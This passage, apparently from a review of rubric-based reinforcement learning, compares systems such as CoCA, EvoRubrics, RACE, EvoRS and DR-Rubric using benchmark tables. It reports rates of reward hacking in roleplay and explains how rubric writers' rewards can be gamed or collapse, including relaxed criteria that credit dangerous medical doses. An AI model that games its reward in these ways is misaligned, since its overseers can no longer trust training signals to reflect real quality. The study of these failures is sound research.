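| Discriminative | some meet it | any result | leaves it unchanged |
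| Regressive | all meet it | some fail it | leaves it unchanged |

For learnable criteria, CoCA searches the answers written with the rubric in view for one that meets all the criteria and clearly outscores the best answer written without it. If it finds one, it shows that answer to a copy of the policy and trains the policy to match the copy's word-by-word predictions. This gives the policy more detailed guidance than a single reward for the whole answer. If no answer qualifies, CoCA also uses GRPO to improve the answers written with the rubric in view.

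With Qwen3-8B, CoCA averaged 66.4 on seven tests in medicine, science and psychology, compared with 65.4 for OnlineRubrics, 64.0 for fixed rubrics and 50.5 for the untrained model. The methods ranked the same with two smaller models. When Zhang and colleagues changed the criteria but left out the extra teaching, the HealthBench score rose from 41.9 to 46.3, close to the full method's 46.9. But the score on LLMEval-Med, which uses real clinical questions, fell from 49.9 to 48.7, while the full method reached 52.8. Adjusting the difficulty of the criteria is therefore not enough by itself to improve medical answers in general.

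Loosening a criterion can also reward dangerous answers. If every answer gives the dangerous dose of 780 mEq, a rewriter might relax "recommends about 150 mEq" to "recommends less than the calculated total". An answer that recommends 600 mEq would then earn credit. CoCA instructs the rewriter to preserve the intent of each criterion, but in this case a partly corrected dose is still dangerous.

### Training the rubric writer

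The systems described so far use an existing model to write new criteria. Another approach trains the writer along with the policy, so that it learns which criteria are useful. Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, do this at every step. The policy writes several answers, the writer produces several rubrics, and a judge scores every answer with every rubric. The policy's reward for an answer is its average score across the rubrics. The writer's reward for a rubric combines four measures:

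- how widely the rubric spreads the answers' scores;
- how different its criteria are from one another;
- how closely it resembles a rubric written in advance;
- how much the policy's answers improve, by the standard of the earlier rubric, when the policy revises them with the new one.

The last two tie the writer to an outside standard. For prompts without an existing rubric, Ding and colleagues also tried a version that drops the resemblance measure and judges improvement by the new rubric itself, and they still report meaningful gains. But in this version, the writer can earn a high reward with criteria that have little to do with quality, as long as they are varied, distinguish between answers and are easy to satisfy on a second attempt. The system still depends on an outside judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, and on initial training with answers from DeepSeek-R1.

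Chen and colleagues' system, RACE, trains the rubric writer only when the rubrics stop distinguishing between answers. When the answers in a group get nearly equal rewards, RACE skips the group if the answers are also nearly the same. If they differ, it attributes the similar rewards to the rubric and saves the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Once enough groups have high, nearly identical scores, RACE pauses policy training and trains the writer on the saved pairs until the writer's improvement levels off.

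During this phase, a new rubric earns a reward based on how far it separates the two answers:

$$\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{m_{\text{new}}}{\max(|m_{\text{old}}|,\,0.05)},\,-1,\,1\right),$$

where $m_{\text{old}}$ and $m_{\text{new}}$ are the higher-scoring answer's leads under the old and new rubrics. Suppose the old scores were 0.81 and 0.80. A new rubric that gives 0.90 and 0.80 earns the full reward of 1, while one that reverses those two scores earns -1.

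The weakness is that the old rubric's scores determine which answer should win, even though the system saved the pair because those scores were equal or nearly equal. If the 0.01 lead was a grading error, the writer learns to magnify it. If the scores were tied, a fixed rule picks the winner, and the writer is rewarded for matching an arbitrary choice.

RACE still did well on tests that don't depend on its rubrics. After 500 policy updates, it averaged 73.0 on eight tests of mathematics, programming, reasoning and knowledge, compared with 71.3 for EvoLM, which uses a fixed schedule, and 71.0 for fixed rubrics from GPT-4.1. A policy trained with a newer Skywork preference reward model averaged 63.5. Two reasoning tests account for almost 60% of the gap between RACE and Skywork, so the comparison is weak evidence about open-ended answers. It also omits the untrained model's score, so we can't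 tell whether Skywork's reward made the model worse or just failed to improve it.

### Changing how the reward adds up

A new criterion may not help if the problem is how the system scores or combines the criteria. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer with made-up statistics. A criterion about evidence might lower the answer's overall score only slightly, whereas a separate penalty could cancel most of its reward.

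Every five training steps, a model examines recent answers and their scores and tries to find out what is going wrong. It can then propose changes to the criteria, how the grader scores them, or how a program combines the results. The system tests each proposal on the same recent answers and adopts the best one, if any helps.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on writing and on roleplay, in which the model speaks as a fictional character. The table gives averages from three model judges and the share of roleplay answers that showed known forms of reward hacking.

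| Reward | Writing | Roleplay | Reward hacking in roleplay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.9 | 60.9 | 6.1% |
| Fixed list for each task | 56.3 | 59.9 | 7.4% |
| Fixed rubric for each prompt | 56.5 | 60.0 | 8.5% |
| Method from DR Tulu | 56.2 | 59.6 | 9.6% |
| Open Rubric System | 56.4 | 58.6 | 8.8% |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 65.7 | 5.3% |

The differences are small in writing, but in roleplay EvoRS was the only reward that improved the policy. When the system could change only the criteria, the roleplay score fell to 61.2, barely above the untrained model's. Li and colleagues also trained a new policy from the start with EvoRS's final reward system, kept fixed throughout. This policy scored 60.6, much worse than the one trained while the system was changing, which is good evidence for changing the reward during training.

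Adaptations of DR Tulu's method did worse than fixed rubrics here and in the RARE experiments. Other teams made these adaptations and may not have tuned them as carefully as their own systems. The tasks also differ, since a research question has relevant documents to draw criteria from and a roleplay or film script usually does not.

### When the policy writes its own criteria

*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* introduces DR-Rubric, in which a model searches the web over several rounds for relevant facts and common errors, then turns the findings into criteria. This model can be GPT-5, Gemini, or the policy itself, which trains on the resulting rubrics and then writes new ones for the next round.

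The table compares versions of the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The first two tests ask for research answers, and the last two are multiple-choice tests.

| Source of the rubrics | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 69.9 | 39.4 | 50.8 | 73.8 |
| Existing datasets | 73.2 | 42.6 | 54.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-5 | 73.7 | 43.0 | 54.0 | 74.8 |
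| Gemini | 71.7 | 41.5 | 57.3 | 75.0 |
| The policy, first round | 70.2 | 39.2 | 57.0 | 77.5 |
| The policy, third round | 72.4 | 39.5 | 55.8 | 78.0 |

The policy's own rubrics raised its scores on the multiple-choice tests. On DeepResearch Bench, which tests the open-ended work that rubrics are meant for, they had not improved its reports after three rounds, whereas rubrics from GPT-5, a more capable model, added 3.6 points.

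When the process continued, a 30-billion-parameter policy's average score on research tasks fell from 51.3 to 22.7 in the fourth round, and training broke down in the fifth. Each round had trained the next rubric writer on rewards that were already distorted. Web access did not prevent this, because the same model chose what to search for and which findings became criteria.

The researchers found that the share of rewards that were either 0 or at least 0.99 could serve as a warning sign. They propose stopping training when this share, $P_n$ in round $n$, exceeds $\max(0.15,\,2P_{n-1})$. In the 30-billion-parameter run, the share was 0.096, 0.054 and then 0.195, so the rule would have stopped training after the third round, before the collapse. A 14-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, but two models are little evidence for a general threshold.

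### What anchors the criteria

When the policy, the rubric writer and the grader are all models, they can converge on a poor standard, so something outside the loop has to limit that drift. The table shows what each system uses to limit it and the most independent check on its results.

| System | Outside anchor | Most independent check |
|---|---|---|
| OnlineRubrics | human-written rubrics | questions with fixed answers |
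| DR Tulu | retrieved documents | factual questions; human-written or human-checked rubrics |
| RARE | initial rubrics from GPT-5.4 | people comparing 60 pairs of scripts |
| CoCA | existing rubrics, including physicians' | three model judges not used in training |
| EvoRubrics | existing rubrics, or none | tests scored by the training judge |
| RACE | none beyond a frozen judge | questions with fixed answers and program checks |
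| EvoRS | an initial list of criteria | three model judges |
| DR-Rubric | retrieved documents | multiple-choice questions |

Human preference labels are another possible anchor. Rubric-ARM, which uses them, averaged 70.8 in the RACE comparison, 2.2 points below RACE. But preference labels add information about what people like in open-ended answers, which tests of mathematics and general knowledge measure poorly. Some systems use known correct answers instead, which limits them to tasks that have such answers. A reference answer can supply facts for an open-ended task, but it stays the same as the policy changes, so it doesn't help recognise new kinds of fault.

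None of these studies shows that rewriting removes the need for experts. In the OnlineRubrics experiments, replacing model-written rubrics with human-written ones raised held-out scores by 2.2 points on general prompts and 2.1 on expert prompts. Adding new criteria to the human-written rubrics during training raised scores by up to a further 2.2 and 2.3 points. Human authors contributed about as much as the rewriting did, although the same kind of author also wrote the test rubrics. The experiments did not add new criteria to the model-written rubrics, so they can't show whether rewriting would have made those rubrics as effective as the human-written ones.

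RARE improved scripts without expert rubrics, but Tian and colleagues compared it only with fixed, model-written rubrics. Medicine and law still lack an experiment that compares a model-written rubric that changes during training with an expert's fixed rubric, and has experts judge the answers. Until then, the safer conclusion is that rewriting the rubric spares experts from having to predict every fault, but someone still has to decide which differences matter.

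### Separating answers and judging quality

Most of these systems favour criteria that spread the scores, because GRPO needs them to differ. But a criterion about headings or length can spread scores as much as one about accuracy. Zhang and colleagues make this criticism of earlier methods, and the EvoRS results support it. In roleplay, the DR Tulu method produced the widest spread of rewards among the four systems with a reported figure, more than twice that of EvoRS. But the policy trained with the DR Tulu method scored below the untrained model and had the highest rate of reward hacking.

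Chen and colleagues tested whether RACE's rubrics helped a judge choose the better answer on RewardBench 2, where the correct choice is already known. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, accuracy averaged 65.7% using RACE's rubrics and 63.4% using EvoLM's. So training the rubric writer to separate answers had not made its rubrics arbitrary, despite the weakness in its reward.

The most direct evidence is a blind human comparison of the finished scripts. Five doctoral students in computer science judged 60 pairs, with three ratings for each pair. They preferred the script from RARE's flaw-based training in 38 pairs and the one from training with fixed rubrics in 13, with no clear winner in the other nine. Counting those nine as half a win each gives RARE a win rate of 70.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 60.0% to 80.8%. The students were not professional scriptwriters, but they had no part in writing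 the criteria, and they preferred the same method as the model judges did.
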